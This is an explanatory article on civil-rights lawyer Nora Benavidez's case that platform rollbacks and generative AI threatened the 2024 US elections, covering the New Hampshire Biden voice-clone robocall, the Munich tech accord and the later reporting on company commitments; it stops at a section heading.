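# Nora Benavidez on AI-generated disinformation and the 2024 US elections

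## What Benavidez warned of before the 2024 election

Nora Benavidez, an American civil-rights and constitutional lawyer, is senior counsel and director of digital justice and civil rights at Free Press, a US advocacy organisation that campaigns on media and technology policy. Before the US elections of November 2024, Benavidez warned that social media companies had given up many of their defences against election lies just as artificial intelligence was making such lies cheaper to produce. Benavidez made this case in reports, essays, interviews and testimony to Canada's parliament. In February 2024, technology companies announced the Munich accord, a voluntary pledge on deceptive AI, which Benavidez dismissed as inadequate.

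In the first minute of the Canadian testimony, Benavidez clarified that Free Press is not the news site The Free Press. In Free Press' *2023 Annual Report*, its leaders look back on twenty years of work with a companion organisation, Free Press Action, on net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike), media consolidation and local journalism.

Benavidez came to disinformation from voting rights and free speech. At the Georgia branch of the American Civil Liberties Union they litigated voting-rights and First Amendment cases, according to Free Press' *Nora Benavidez*, a staff biography. At the writers' group PEN America they started a programme on media literacy and disinformation and led a lawsuit against Donald Trump over retaliation against journalists, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Nora Benavidez*. That history helps to explain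 their caution about state power. Benavidez (2023), in *The Era of Big Tech Minimalism*, attacked a court order that limited contact between Biden administration officials and the platforms, yet granted that "we should be wary of government intrusions into private speech". Their voting-rights background shows in an anecdote they told Harris (2024) in *Disinformation Floods U.S. Election Campaign, Fueling Anger and Distrust*, a radio interview from October 2024. People in their community used to telephone with rumours of police pulling people over, and the only way to check was to drive to the corner.

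Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, video or imagery that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. A voice clone is a deepfake of a person's voice, made from recordings of it. Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive others. Content moderation is a platform's review of posts and ads and its decisions to label them, remove them or show them to fewer people, which is called downranking. Human review is checking by trained staff rather than by automated tools alone. A trust and safety team writes and enforces a platform's rules on harmful content. Free Press uses "Big Lie" to mean the false claim that the 2020 presidential election was stolen.

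### The New Hampshire robocall

The best-known American case of the danger came shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024. Thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, according to Michigan Public's *AI fakes raise election risks as lawmakers and tech companies scramble*, an NPR story from the following month. The recording included the Biden catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and urged Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in November. The caller ID pointed to Kathy Sullivan, a former state party chair who was leading a write-in campaign for Biden, but she had no part in the call.

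Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for Biden's long-shot Democratic rival Dean Phillips, told The Washington Post that he had commissioned the recording. He hired a magician, Paul Carpenter, who cloned the voice with software from the company ElevenLabs. Kramer said the job took less than 30 minutes. *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reports that it took under 20 minutes and cost one dollar. Kramer said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI, and asked what someone with real money might do if anybody could do this.

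By early February New Hampshire's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation into Life Corp., a Texas telecom company, and ordered it to stop the calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under existing robocall law. But the Brennan Center pointed out that callers may still use a voice clone if the recipient has consented in advance, and that political robocalls to landlines need no consent at all. Landline users are disproportionately over 65. The League of Women Voters of New Hampshire, a voting advocacy group, then sued Kramer and two telecom companies in federal court under the Voting Rights Act and the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. It accused them of intimidating, coercing and deceiving voters, and asked the judge to fine them and bar further AI robocalls.

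Robocalls had misled voters before without AI. On the day of Texas's 2020 presidential primary, they told people that voting would take place a day later. In New Hampshire, AI added a trusted voice at almost no cost. Dan Weiner of the Brennan Center told NPR that AI was less a "free-standing threat" than a "threat amplifier", and Benavidez's case rests on much the same idea. But the New Hampshire robocall fits only part of her case, because she was chiefly worried about social media. The call went out by telephone, so no platform's moderators could have taken it down and no personalised feed selected its audience.

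### The argument, and its first step

Five days before the vote, Benavidez and Karr (2024), in *Tracking Platform Integrity on the Eve of the Election*, put most of the argument into two paragraphs. Timothy Karr is a colleague at Free Press, so the wording is not Benavidez's alone, but the steps match what Benavidez said elsewhere:

1. AI tools let people who want to deceive make fake content faster than before, and for free.
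2. Platforms have abandoned the policies, and dismissed many of the staff, that once kept such content in check.
3. Ranking algorithms deliver the content to the users most likely to fall for it, and political advertising pays for the delivery.
4. The false claims frighten people away from voting, or incite threats and violence.

The two supported their claim that AI makes disinformation cheaper with one sentence and a link to news coverage. Kramer's voice clone reportedly cost a dollar, which is stronger evidence. In 2024 there was little evidence that AI could tailor disinformation effectively to particular voters. Josh Lawson of the Aspen Institute, a former Facebook elections lawyer, described to NPR a future scenario in which a synthetic caller gives each voter false information about their own polling place, in whatever language they speak. The Brennan Center shared the worry but acknowledged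 a study that cast doubt on how well OpenAI's GPT-4 could target messages at particular groups, and it warned against expecting AI to override partisanship. It argued that a tiny effect on each of several million people could still matter.

### *Big Tech Backslide*

Benavidez did most of their own research on the second step. On 7 December 2023 Free Press (2023) released *Big Tech Backslide*, a report by Benavidez on Meta, Twitter (by then renamed X) and YouTube. Benavidez went through a year of changes at the three companies and recorded which policies they had withdrawn, how many people they had laid off and which banned accounts they had let back in. Benavidez found that the companies had removed 17 policies against hate and disinformation and laid off more than 40,000 employees and contractors in total.

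The 17 rollbacks include YouTube's decision, announced in June 2023, to stop removing false claims of fraud in past US elections. MediaPost's *Report Blasts Social Platforms For Changing Course On Misinformation, Political Ads* (2023) noted that X reopened to political advertising for the first time since 2019 and that Meta allowed political advertisers to question the result of the 2020 presidential election. X also ended its COVID-19 disinformation policy, dissolved its Trust and Safety Council and restored thousands of banned accounts under what its owner, Elon Musk, called a "general amnesty". It removed the button American users had for reporting election disinformation, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety*.

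The layoff figure is easier to misread because it covers staff of every kind. Free Press announced it without a breakdown, saying only that "many" of the losses fell on trust and safety teams, so it doesn't show how many moderators the companies lost. Benavidez also gave the Canadian committee two totals on the same day, "nearly 40,000" aloud and "nearly 41,000" in writing.

Five months earlier, an independent check by Wenn (2023) for the fact-checking site PolitiFact found that most of the election-misinformation policies of YouTube, Twitter, TikTok and Meta had not changed since the 2022 midterms. This milder finding is compatible with Benavidez's, since she also counted rules on hate and other subjects and covered several more months. Wenn agreed with Benavidez that enforcement was inconsistent and that layoffs had hindered fact-checking, problems that may matter more than the written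 rules.

This would matter little if moderation did not work, but Benavidez cited the 2020 election as evidence that it does. By her account, Meta switched on emergency "break-glass" measures before the election to slow the spread of harmful posts, then switched them off after the vote. Harmful content surged, which created the conditions for the "Big Lie" and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The timing gives her argument some support, but a sitting president was disputing the election during those weeks, and false claims would have multiplied under almost any settings. YouTube drew the opposite conclusion from its own experience, and justified its change of policy by saying that removing lies about the 2020 election had made no meaningful difference. Benavidez reported this explanation without offering data against it.

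### Where AI comes in

Before the 2024 election, Benavidez warned primarily about platforms and secondarily about AI. In announcing *Big Tech Backslide*, she named five threats: fast-spreading disinformation and fake news stories; deepfakes and generative AI that mislead voters about candidates and their positions; lax rules on political advertising; content that discourages voting; and false imagery about polling places. All but the second were familiar well before generative AI, though AI could make each of them worse. In her opening statement to the Canadian committee, she mentioned AI by name only once, when she complained that the companies had weakened their privacy policies to give AI tools access to user data.

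Benavidez also warned about AI as a replacement for the people who had left, telling Harris in the October interview that the companies "all promise" their AI can do the job that humans used to do, but "we know that that's ...". Benavidez gave no evidence for this on air. The 2023 *Tech Policy Press* essay had claimed more broadly that Meta, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube lacked the policies, AI systems and staff to limit harm around elections. It based this on Free Press's 2022 grading of the four platforms against 15 recommendations. That grading reviewed policies and practice but did not test how accurately any AI system classified posts.

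Others have supplied some of what was missing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, looked back at 2020, when the pandemic abruptly cut the number of human moderators and platforms relied more on automation. It judged the result a step backwards for transparency, free expression and users' chances of appeal. In The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (2025), a Bloomberg story, 12 of 13 moderators said the tools their employers supplied made the work harder. One of them, in Kazakhstan, estimated that the AI's suggestions were wrong around 80% of the time. This is a small sample of people whose jobs are at stake, and they were describing the tools of 2025. According to the same story, automation is good at blocking re-uploads of material already known to be bad, such as videos of mass shootings. A new rumour about a polling place is harder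 to block because there is no earlier copy to match it against.

TikTok laid off hundreds of moderators in October 2024 as it shifted work to AI. Benavidez and Karr listed the layoffs among the year's setbacks but added that none of those moderators had handled US election content.

### Feeds, advertisements and voters

Benavidez found the third step hardest to prove. In the radio interview, they said that platforms collect data about each user and use it to choose what to show, so two people's feeds "might look really different". Someone with a given set of beliefs or Facebook groups can receive content that their neighbour never sees. This description is uncontroversial, but it doesn't establish whether feeds steer election lies towards the people most vulnerable to them.

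In December 2023, a Canadian MP asked about this targeting. Benavidez first conceded that it is "difficult to quantify" because the companies disclose so little (Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage, *Evidence, Number 103*, 2023), but a few sentences later nonetheless said that the platforms had targeted Black, Latino and Native American users "with laser-like precision". When another MP asked later in the session whether the platforms mainly spread right-wing or left-wing content, Benavidez said the evidence was "anecdotal" at best, then cited research by New York University's Ad Observatory finding that far-right and extremist content drew over six times the engagement of politically neutral content. Engagement measures what users clicked and shared, so the ratio alone doesn't show whether the difference came from the algorithm, the audience's tastes, or both.

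The evidence on advertising is better. Benavidez and Karr reported that political advertisers spent $619 million on Google and Meta between January 2023 and August 2024, and that 45 percent of it came from groups that hide some or all of their donors. They also cited a BBC investigation that found hundreds of Facebook and Instagram ads falsely claiming that noncitizens were voting. These findings support the claim that platforms were taking money to distribute election lies, but they do not show that AI made the ads or that the ads changed anyone's behaviour.

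Benavidez relied mostly on examples for the last step, behaviour. They told the committee that in 2020 some users saw posts warning that police or others might be waiting at polling places, which played on existing fears of intimidation. The Brennan Center describes the same pattern in 2018 and 2020, when operatives spread false claims in Latino communities that immigration officers were patrolling voting sites. These attempts are well documented, but Benavidez did not estimate how many people stayed at home because of them. Their main example of violence was 6 January, which Free Press had been pointing to for some time. Free Press' *2022 Annual Report* mentions an earlier study, *Empty Promises*, that warned of real-world violence from lies about election results. By October 2024 Benavidez and Karr could also cite press reports of threats against election officials.

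### "Cannot be trusted to govern themselves"

Benavidez's explanation for these gaps was the main subject of the Canadian testimony. On the day *Big Tech Backslide* came out, Benavidez appeared before the House of Commons heritage committee, which was studying how technology giants avoid regulation. *Testimony of Nora Benavidez* (Benavidez, 2023) argued that the companies had responded to years of documented harm with "disinterest" and then began obstructing the people who documented it.

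Facebook cut off the Ad Observatory in 2021, after the project had spent months researching Facebook's advertising tools. Twitter raised the price of its API, which lets outside software collect data from the platform, beyond what most researchers could afford. The major platforms also required advance notice of what researchers meant to publish, which Benavidez saw as effectively a veto. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Media Matters for America, both critics of Twitter. Benavidez also cited pressure from Congress, where Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, had demanded documents from academics who study disinformation, and some of them had pulled back from the work.

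From this record Benavidez concluded that technology companies "cannot be trusted to govern themselves". The argument has some force even for someone who doubts the third step, since a company that withholds the data needed to test a charge is in a poor position to complain that the charge is unproven. That doesn't make the charge true, but it does support a demand for disclosure most directly. In the closing minutes, Benavidez backed bills to make platforms reveal how their algorithms work. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #103 for Canadian Heritage* records the practical reason Benavidez gave: "Companies often will acquiesce under threat of regulation."

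## The Munich accord and the dispute over voluntary promises

On 16 February 2024, ten weeks after *Big Tech Backslide* came out, 20 technology companies made a new promise, the Munich accord, at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of political leaders and security officials. They included the companies behind all three platforms that *Big Tech Backslide* covered: Meta, X and Google, which owns YouTube.

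The AI Elections Accord's launch press release, *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), lists the first 20 signatories. Meta, X, TikTok, Snap and LinkedIn run social platforms. Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Microsoft, Nota, OpenAI and Stability AI make or host AI tools. The rest are the chip designer Arm, the security companies McAfee and Trend Micro, and Truepic, which sells technology for authenticating photos and video. In the Associated Press story *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024), O'Brien and Swenson called X's signature one of the day's biggest surprises, given Musk's cuts to moderation, and noted that Midjourney, a popular image generator, had not signed.

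### What the companies signed

The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) concerns "Deceptive AI Election Content". The signatories define this as convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials or other important figures in an election, or that give voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote.

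The accord's definition of deceptive content does not cover text, so it excludes a chatbot's wrong answer about a polling date. It also excludes AI models meant for research or mainly for business customers. The New Hampshire robocall would have qualified as deceptive content. ElevenLabs, whose software cloned Biden's voice, signed the accord, but the telecom companies that carried the call did not.

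The signatories set themselves seven goals: prevention, provenance (recording where a file came from), detection, "responsive protection" when an incident occurs, evaluation of what they learn, public awareness, and resilience. To pursue them, they made eight commitments "through 2024", each applying only where it is relevant to a company's services:

1. Develop technology that identifies realistic AI-made content or certifies the origin of authentic content.
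2. Assess their AI models for the risk of producing deceptive election content.
3. Seek to detect such content on their platforms.
4. Seek to "appropriately address" what they detect.
5. Share best practices with other companies, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals.
6. Tell the public how they deal with such content.
7. Keep consulting civil society groups, academics and other experts.
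8. Support public education about the problem.

The fourth commitment matters most to a voter who is about to see a deepfake, but it is one of the loosest. Its examples of suitable action are publishing a policy and giving users context about AI-made content. As O'Brien and Swenson pointed out, the companies did not commit to ban or remove deepfakes. The accord has an end date but no earlier deadlines, and it includes no requirement to report progress, no auditor and no penalty.

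### The signatories' defence

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told O'Brien and Swenson that no single company, government or civil society organisation could deal with the technology alone. One practical reason is that some companies make the tools that can produce deepfakes while others run the services where deepfakes spread, as Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024) explained in defending the accord on the day it launched. An image generator can attach a signed record of a picture's origin using C2PA, a standard named after the coalition that developed it. But the record helps voters only if the platform where the picture appears reads it and shows them a label. Microsoft conceded that bad actors can remove the record, and wanted invisible watermarks as a second safeguard.

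The companies also had little time. Microsoft described a growing sense in late 2023 that too few people were acting as elections approached. *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024), from Bruegel, a Brussels think tank that had not signed the accord, argued that nobody yet had a complete solution to write into law, and that even a perfect one could not have taken effect before the year's elections. It called complaints about vagueness and the lack of enforcement "valid, but also beside the point". Federal proposals in the United States had gained little traction, according to Michigan Public's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024), although lawmakers in about 32 states had introduced bills on election deepfakes since the start of the year.

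A pledge can also apply across borders more easily than a statute. Microsoft counted more than 65 countries with elections between March and December 2024, and the same few platforms served voters in many of them. Clegg defended the loose wording too, saying that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and that the accord was not meant as a "straitjacket". O'Brien and Swenson thought the vagueness had probably helped attract such a varied group.

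Speed is a good reason to prefer a pledge to a law in February 2024, but it doesn't explain why the pledge had to be so vague. Twenty companies could have volunteered to publish figures every month without waiting for any legislature. Microsoft individually went further than the common text by promising to remove deceptive AI election content from LinkedIn and its gaming network, hear appeals and publish an annual transparency report. If the vagueness helped at all, it was probably by getting signatures from companies that would have refused stricter terms.

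Microsoft called for new legislation in addition to the accord, writing that "no one elected any tech executive or company to lead any country". Several lawmakers who welcomed the accord also saw it as no substitute for law, according to Nextgov's *Tech companies vow to fight deepfake election content* (2024). Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, called it "a constructive step forward" and raised the possibility of new rules. Representative Yvette Clarke, a Democrat, said the accord could not ensure responsible use of AI without enforceable safeguards.

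### Benavidez's statement

Benavidez responded the same day in Free Press' *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024), saying that voluntary promises like this one "simply aren't good enough to meet the global challenges facing democracy".

They opened by charging that technology companies make vague democratic pledges every election cycle "and then fail to fully deliver". As evidence, Free Press placed its count of withdrawn policies and layoffs just above the statement. The companies had retreated, but withdrawing a policy is not quite the same as breaking a pledge. The Brennan Center (2024) noted a closer precedent. About half the signatories had made similar promises to the Biden administration in the summer of 2023, and had since reported too little for outsiders to judge whether they had kept them.

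Benavidez then objected to the remedy, saying, "You can't simply tech around this problem." The signatories agreed with this diagnosis, having written into the accord that no combination of watermarks, metadata and detection tools could fully remove the risk, and that deceptive AI was a political and social problem as well as a technical one. But they concluded that society should help to educate the public, while Benavidez thought the companies should hire people.

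Benavidez argued that automated tools need staff to audit and train them, partly to correct biased results that could restrict free expression. The accord does not promise this, and mentions content moderation services only as one of several things that detection "might include". Benavidez also called for "a human-centered review process for all moderation decisions". The next sentence of her statement suggests that she wanted people to oversee and audit the automated systems rather than check every decision, which no large platform could do. She did not say how many decisions a person should review.

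The accord's signatories had praised AI for helping teams work consistently across many languages. Benavidez replied that they had not committed to staffing the teams who would notice when the software flagged innocent posts or missed a nuance. Supporters defended the accord as global, but a tool that works well in English may fail in other languages without anyone at the company noticing.

Benavidez also wanted human review of every political ad purchase, with platforms slowing and downranking ads before and during the review. The accord doesn't mention advertising. Her ad proposal was probably the easiest part of the statement to carry out, because political ads are far fewer than ordinary posts, they come from paying customers, and a platform can hold them until someone has reviewed them.

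Benavidez qualified their criticism of the accord, calling its principles "nice", saying it remained to be seen whether the companies would do the work, and acknowledging "deeply complex questions about how to moderate AI-generated content". They asked for automated review in local languages alongside human review, so the disagreement was over who supervises the automated systems. Although Benavidez criticised the pledge for being voluntary, they addressed every demand in the statement to the companies and none to lawmakers.

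### Other critics

In *Here's what's at risk if Big Tech doesn't address deceptive AI content*, an opinion piece for CNN, Benavidez's colleague Timothy Karr (2024) asked lawmakers to require regular transparency reports on platforms' AI moderation tools. He complained that the companies had neither banned political deepfakes outright nor agreed to restore their 2020 election teams. But he also wrote that even those larger teams had struggled to stop lies about the 2020 result, which suggests that restoring the old staffing levels would help less than Free Press's demand implies.

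Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, was warmer about the accord. In *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI*, the group's executive vice president, Lisa Gilbert, was "happy to see" the companies act and said that self-policing would help but was not enough. She wanted them to support pending deepfake laws and to hold back risky products, especially text-to-video tools, until adequate safeguards existed. OpenAI had unveiled such a tool the day before. Gilbert's remedy would apply before anyone makes a deepfake, while most of Benavidez's would apply once somebody tries to post it or pay to promote it.

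The Brennan Center thought the accord could make "a real difference" if companies followed through robustly. It regretted that the accord left out AI-generated text, and it doubted the sincerity of Meta and Stability AI, which were giving away AI models that anyone could run without supervision. It complained mainly that nobody could measure progress. It proposed monthly reports on how much AI content each company had removed, what its risk assessments had found, and how many human moderators it employed and in which languages. These reports would have provided much of the information needed to test Benavidez's claims about staffing.

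### What the companies reported

A year later, the Brennan Center tried to find out what the signatories had done. By then, Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr had joined, bringing the total to 27. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) drew on three opportunities for the companies to report their actions: a letter from Senator Warner in May 2024, a progress update on the accord's website that September, and the Brennan Center's own request in December.

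For each occasion, reviewers rated every commitment as met, partly met or not met, or marked it "not applicable" if it was irrelevant to the company's products. They then took each company's best rating from the three occasions as its composite score. The totals below are counts of the composite scores published by the Brennan Center (2025).

| Commitment | Met | Partly met | Not met | Not applicable |
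|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop technology | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Assess AI models for risk | 6 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| Detect deceptive content | 12 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Address deceptive content | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Cooperate across the industry | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Be transparent to the public | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Consult civil society | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Support public awareness | 10 | 4 | 13 | 0 |

Only Google and OpenAI scored "met" on all eight commitments. NetApp and Zefr did not get even a partial mark on any of them. About 85 percent of companies gave Warner some information. Fewer than half contributed to the accord's own progress update, and 12 answered the Brennan Center. The companies said the most about detection and technology, which fits Benavidez's complaint that they were using technology to fight technology. They did worst on assessing their own models, transparency and educating the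 public.

These scores measure what companies reported, which may differ a good deal from what they did. "Not met" can just mean that a company didn't mention the subject. Microsoft scored "not met" on assessing its models, although its launch-day post had listed red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) among the accord's safeguards. Scores could also be too high, because the Brennan Center accepted every claim without checking it. X earned "met" for addressing deceptive content by describing its rules, though nobody tested how well it enforced them. Taking the best of three answers also raised some companies' scores. OpenAI got full marks for risk assessment only because of its reply to the December request, after the US election.

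The scoring was not fully consistent either. OpenAI got a full mark based on red-teaming that the published table describes only in general terms, while Meta got a partial mark for red-teaming because it gave no election-specific examples. The broad pattern probably still holds, but small differences between companies mean little. The Brennan Center blamed much of the uncertainty on the accord's design, since the signatories had agreed on no common measures and given outsiders no power to audit them. It recommended that any future accord include a shared fund to pay for independent audits.

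The companies' answers are relevant to Benavidez's demands for human review. Snap reported that people approved all its political ads before publication and checked any content that reached a large audience. If that is accurate, Snap was already doing what Benavidez had asked of every platform. TikTok does not accept political ads. ElevenLabs reported a growing team of human moderators and a "no-go voices" safeguard that blocks the cloning of certain voices, including those of active political candidates. That safeguard directly addresses the kind of voice cloning used in the New Hampshire case, at least for ElevenLabs customers.

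In a rare disclosure, TikTok said it had found over 97 percent of the videos it removed under its integrity and authenticity rules in the third quarter of 2024 before anyone reported them. The figure does not show how many videos TikTok missed or removed by mistake. Benavidez wanted human auditors to catch both kinds of error.

Warner had applauded the accord, but after reading the first round of answers he came closer to Benavidez's position. In *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2024), released that August, he credited many companies with clear policies and testing but found "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement". Few offered victims of impersonation a clear way to report it, and the industry still had no robust, standard way to share information about harmful content. The signatories had promised to work on these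 areas six months earlier.

### Warner's requests for 2026

The commitments ran only through 2024. As they lapsed, Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) argued for permanent ones, beginning with consistent, well-resourced trust and safety teams. It observed that temporary election measures had missed critical moments outside their dates.

In March 2026, ahead of the midterm elections, Warner wrote to 17 companies, including Midjourney and Musk's AI company xAI, neither of which had signed the Munich accord in 2024. In the letter, published in *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), he called the accord and similar efforts imperfect but said that, along with state laws, they were "some of the only meaningful interventions" available.

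Warner asked AI companies to attach origin records and prominent watermarks to everything their tools produce, to require the same of firms that resell those tools, and to help journalists and civil society groups check suspect media quickly. He asked platforms to screen uploads for these signals, build detectors for content that lacks them, and keep a public database of manipulated media that breaks their rules. His proposals were far more concrete than the accord, but they were still requests. Although he wanted resources for finding impersonation campaigns, he did not ask for human review of political ads or for moderators in particular languages.

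Companies then published their own plans, though not as point-by-point replies to Warner. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) surveyed them in June. OpenAI was adding C2PA records and SynthID, a watermark invented by Google, to the media its tools generated. The Brennan Center had hoped in 2024 that Google would share SynthID with the other signatories, so OpenAI's use of it is an example of the cooperation Clegg and Microsoft had promised, whether or not the accord brought it about. OpenAI also decided to take no political ads that cycle. Anthropic, whose models do not generate images, video or audio, described its testing for election misuse and its threat intelligence team. Google had given politicians access to YouTube's tool for detecting a person's likeness.

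Bernard found less from other companies. Meta explained how it would label AI content in ads but gave no information about safeguards on its own AI models, and xAI had no clear election policies. Microsoft, which had defended the accord at length, did not appear to have updated its commitments for the new election cycle, although Bernard noted that several important statements in 2024 had also come later in the year.

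## What Benavidez asked of platforms and lawmakers

On 9 April 2024, two months after the Munich accord, a coalition organised by Free Press sent demands to the chief executives of Discord, Google, Instagram, Meta, Pinterest, Reddit, Rumble, Snap, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The coalition comprised more than 200 civil-society organisations, researchers and journalists. In Free Press' *More Than 200 Groups Urge Leading Tech Platforms to Implement Election-Integrity Policies* (2024), Benavidez warned that failing to enforce sound election rules and to hire staff for languages other than English would be "catastrophic to free and fair elections worldwide".

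### The six demands

The coalition gave the companies until 22 April to accept or reject six measures. Free Press also put them in a petition, Free Press' *Tell Big Tech Companies*. In outline, the companies were to:

1. Reinstate their election-integrity policies, including moderation of the "Big Lie", and hire enough staff to enforce them across languages.
2. Keep hate and lies out of political ads, have people review every ad purchase, and label ads that contain generative AI.
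3. Require disclosure when political content is AI-generated, ban deepfakes in political ads, promote factual election content, and give their own AI products election rules and adequate trust and safety teams.
4. Downrank election content that someone has flagged until a review is complete.
5. Hold politicians, influencers and other public figures to the same rules as everyone else.
6. Publish how they moderate content and enforce their rules.

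The coalition wanted platforms to treat AI more strictly in ads than in ordinary posts. An unpaid post made with AI would need a disclosure, but a platform would have to refuse a political ad containing a deepfake even if the advertiser had labelled it. The coalition also wanted people to check political ads before publication, with "enhanced scrutiny" of any that contained generative AI, according to The Hill's *Civil advocacy groups press Big Tech on AI-fueled misinformation*.

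Human review matters because an advertiser who wants to deceive voters has no reason to disclose using AI. A reviewer may not recognise a good deepfake, but can check whether a polling date is false. The petition makes no exception for satire, which later became a serious problem for deepfake laws in court. By October, Benavidez and Karr were describing the demand more narrowly, as a ban on the "misleading use" of deepfakes in political ads.

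X's own account of its cuts supported the staffing demand more firmly than Free Press's total of 40,000 layoffs did. CyberScoop's *Civil society groups press platforms to step up election integrity work* reports that X told the House Judiciary Committee it had cut more than 1,000 trust and safety positions since 2022. X also said it planned to hire 100 people for a new trust and safety centre in Texas.

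### *Democracy Deferred*

Benavidez and Jessica González, then co-chief executive of Free Press, published the results in *Democracy Deferred* on 25 April 2024. They counted eight replies from the 12 platforms, which came in six letters because Google answered for YouTube and Meta for Instagram. X acknowledged the coalition's letter without answering it, and Discord, Rumble and Twitch did not respond.

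No platform earned the top rating, "adequate". Benavidez and González rated Reddit, Snap and TikTok "partial", and Google, YouTube, Meta's Facebook and Instagram, and Pinterest "insufficient". They gave a "fail" to the four companies that did not really answer. No company answered the six demands with a plain yes or no, gave a timetable, or promised to remove "Big Lie" content.

They also found that nobody had promised to add trust and safety staff. Two days earlier, Free Press had said in its preliminary findings that only TikTok had committed to hiring more human reviewers. TikTok had actually reported employing 40,000 trust and safety staff and planning to spend $2 billion on that work. Those figures don't show whether staffing or spending was rising.

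The companies differed more over AI in political ads than the overall ratings suggest:

| Company | Deepfakes in political ads | Disclosure of AI | Human review of political ads | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Allowed | Required in certain cases | No commitment | Insufficient |
| Google | No general ban; YouTube barred manipulated content that risked "egregious harm" | Required where local law calls for advertiser verification | No general commitment | Insufficient |
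| Reddit | Banned | Required | Yes | Partial |
| Snap | Checked for "misleading" AI | No promise to label every AI ad | Yes, before publication | Partial |

Reddit had promised nearly everything the coalition wanted on AI ads, but it made no commitment on the "Big Lie" or staffing and did not explain how it moderated other languages. It was also an easier case than Meta or Google, because it accepted only US federal political ads, and only from campaigns that had first held a live question-and-answer session with its users. Google's policy disappointed Benavidez and González most. They praised its concrete examples of clear disclosures, but the policy tied the duty to disclose to local law, which left out many countries, including some where democracy was weakest.

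Like the Brennan Center's later scores for the accord, these ratings measured promises, not enforcement, as Benavidez and González acknowledged.

### The October update

On 28 October, eight days before the election, Free Press met TikTok and X, both of which had sent new replies. Meta sent links to its election plans but did not agree to a meeting. YouTube did not answer two messages. In their update of 31 October, Benavidez and Karr judged that TikTok was following the recommendations most closely, because it had strengthened its election work and was consulting outside experts. X said that Community Notes, its system of user-written corrections, was enough. Benavidez and Karr disagreed, citing research that found the notes missed most disinformation.

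The same update includes evidence that cooperation did not guarantee results. TikTok bans political ads, but the campaign group Global Witness found that it had approved half of a set of test ads containing false election information. In the study's headline, Global Witness said YouTube, which had ignored Free Press, had succeeded where TikTok and Facebook had failed.

Meta, Google, Snap and YouTube had said in April that they planned to flag misleading AI content. Six months later, Benavidez and Karr could not tell what had resulted from these plans because the companies published so little. They also accused Meta of hiding political posts in general, including useful information about voting. That complaint complicates the demand for downranking, since a platform can reduce the reach of election lies by reducing the reach of all political posts.

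### What Benavidez wanted from lawmakers

Benavidez had already addressed lawmakers in *Big Tech Backslide*, where they kept the requests to companies and the requests to legislators in separate lists. The companies were to rebuild their teams, restore their policies and review political ads better. According to Free Press, US lawmakers were to:

- limit the data that companies collect and keep;
- ban algorithmic discrimination and set guardrails against abuses of AI;
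- require regular transparency and disclosure from platforms;
- support a private right to sue;
- use the powers of federal agencies and the White House to hold companies accountable.

In Canadian testimony on the same day, Benavidez also proposed a tax on online advertising to pay for local, independent and non-commercial journalism. *How Tech Companies & Policymakers Can Fight AI Harms* (2023), a guide from Free Press Action, had listed specific bills, including the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act and the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. The listed bills deal with data, discrimination and transparency, and none is about election deepfakes.

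Benavidez asked for binding rules on how companies use data and what they disclose, while asking the companies themselves to label AI ads, refuse deepfakes and hire reviewers. The phrase "guardrails against the abuses of AI technology" could cover a deepfake law, but it is too general to show that she supported one.

The April demands are therefore open to Benavidez's own objection to the Munich accord, that voluntary promises aren't good enough. Companies could refuse the coalition as freely as they could ignore the accord, and X did refuse. But the demands were better designed than the accord, because they were specific enough for a company to accept or reject, they came with a deadline, and someone outside the industry published the answers. Benavidez told the coalition's April briefing that replies "should not be taken as fulfillment" of the companies' accountability.

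*Democracy Deferred* ends with suggestions for putting pressure on companies without a law. Journalists would scrutinise the companies' promises, advertisers and investors would press for more, and Apple and Google would check whether Discord, Rumble, Twitch and X complied with app store rules. This might sway a company that depends on advertisers, but Musk, by Benavidez and Karr's account, had lost many major advertisers and nearly 80 percent of X's value without changing course. Benavidez's objection to the accord therefore still applies to the company demands, though with less force.

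### The free-speech case against mandates

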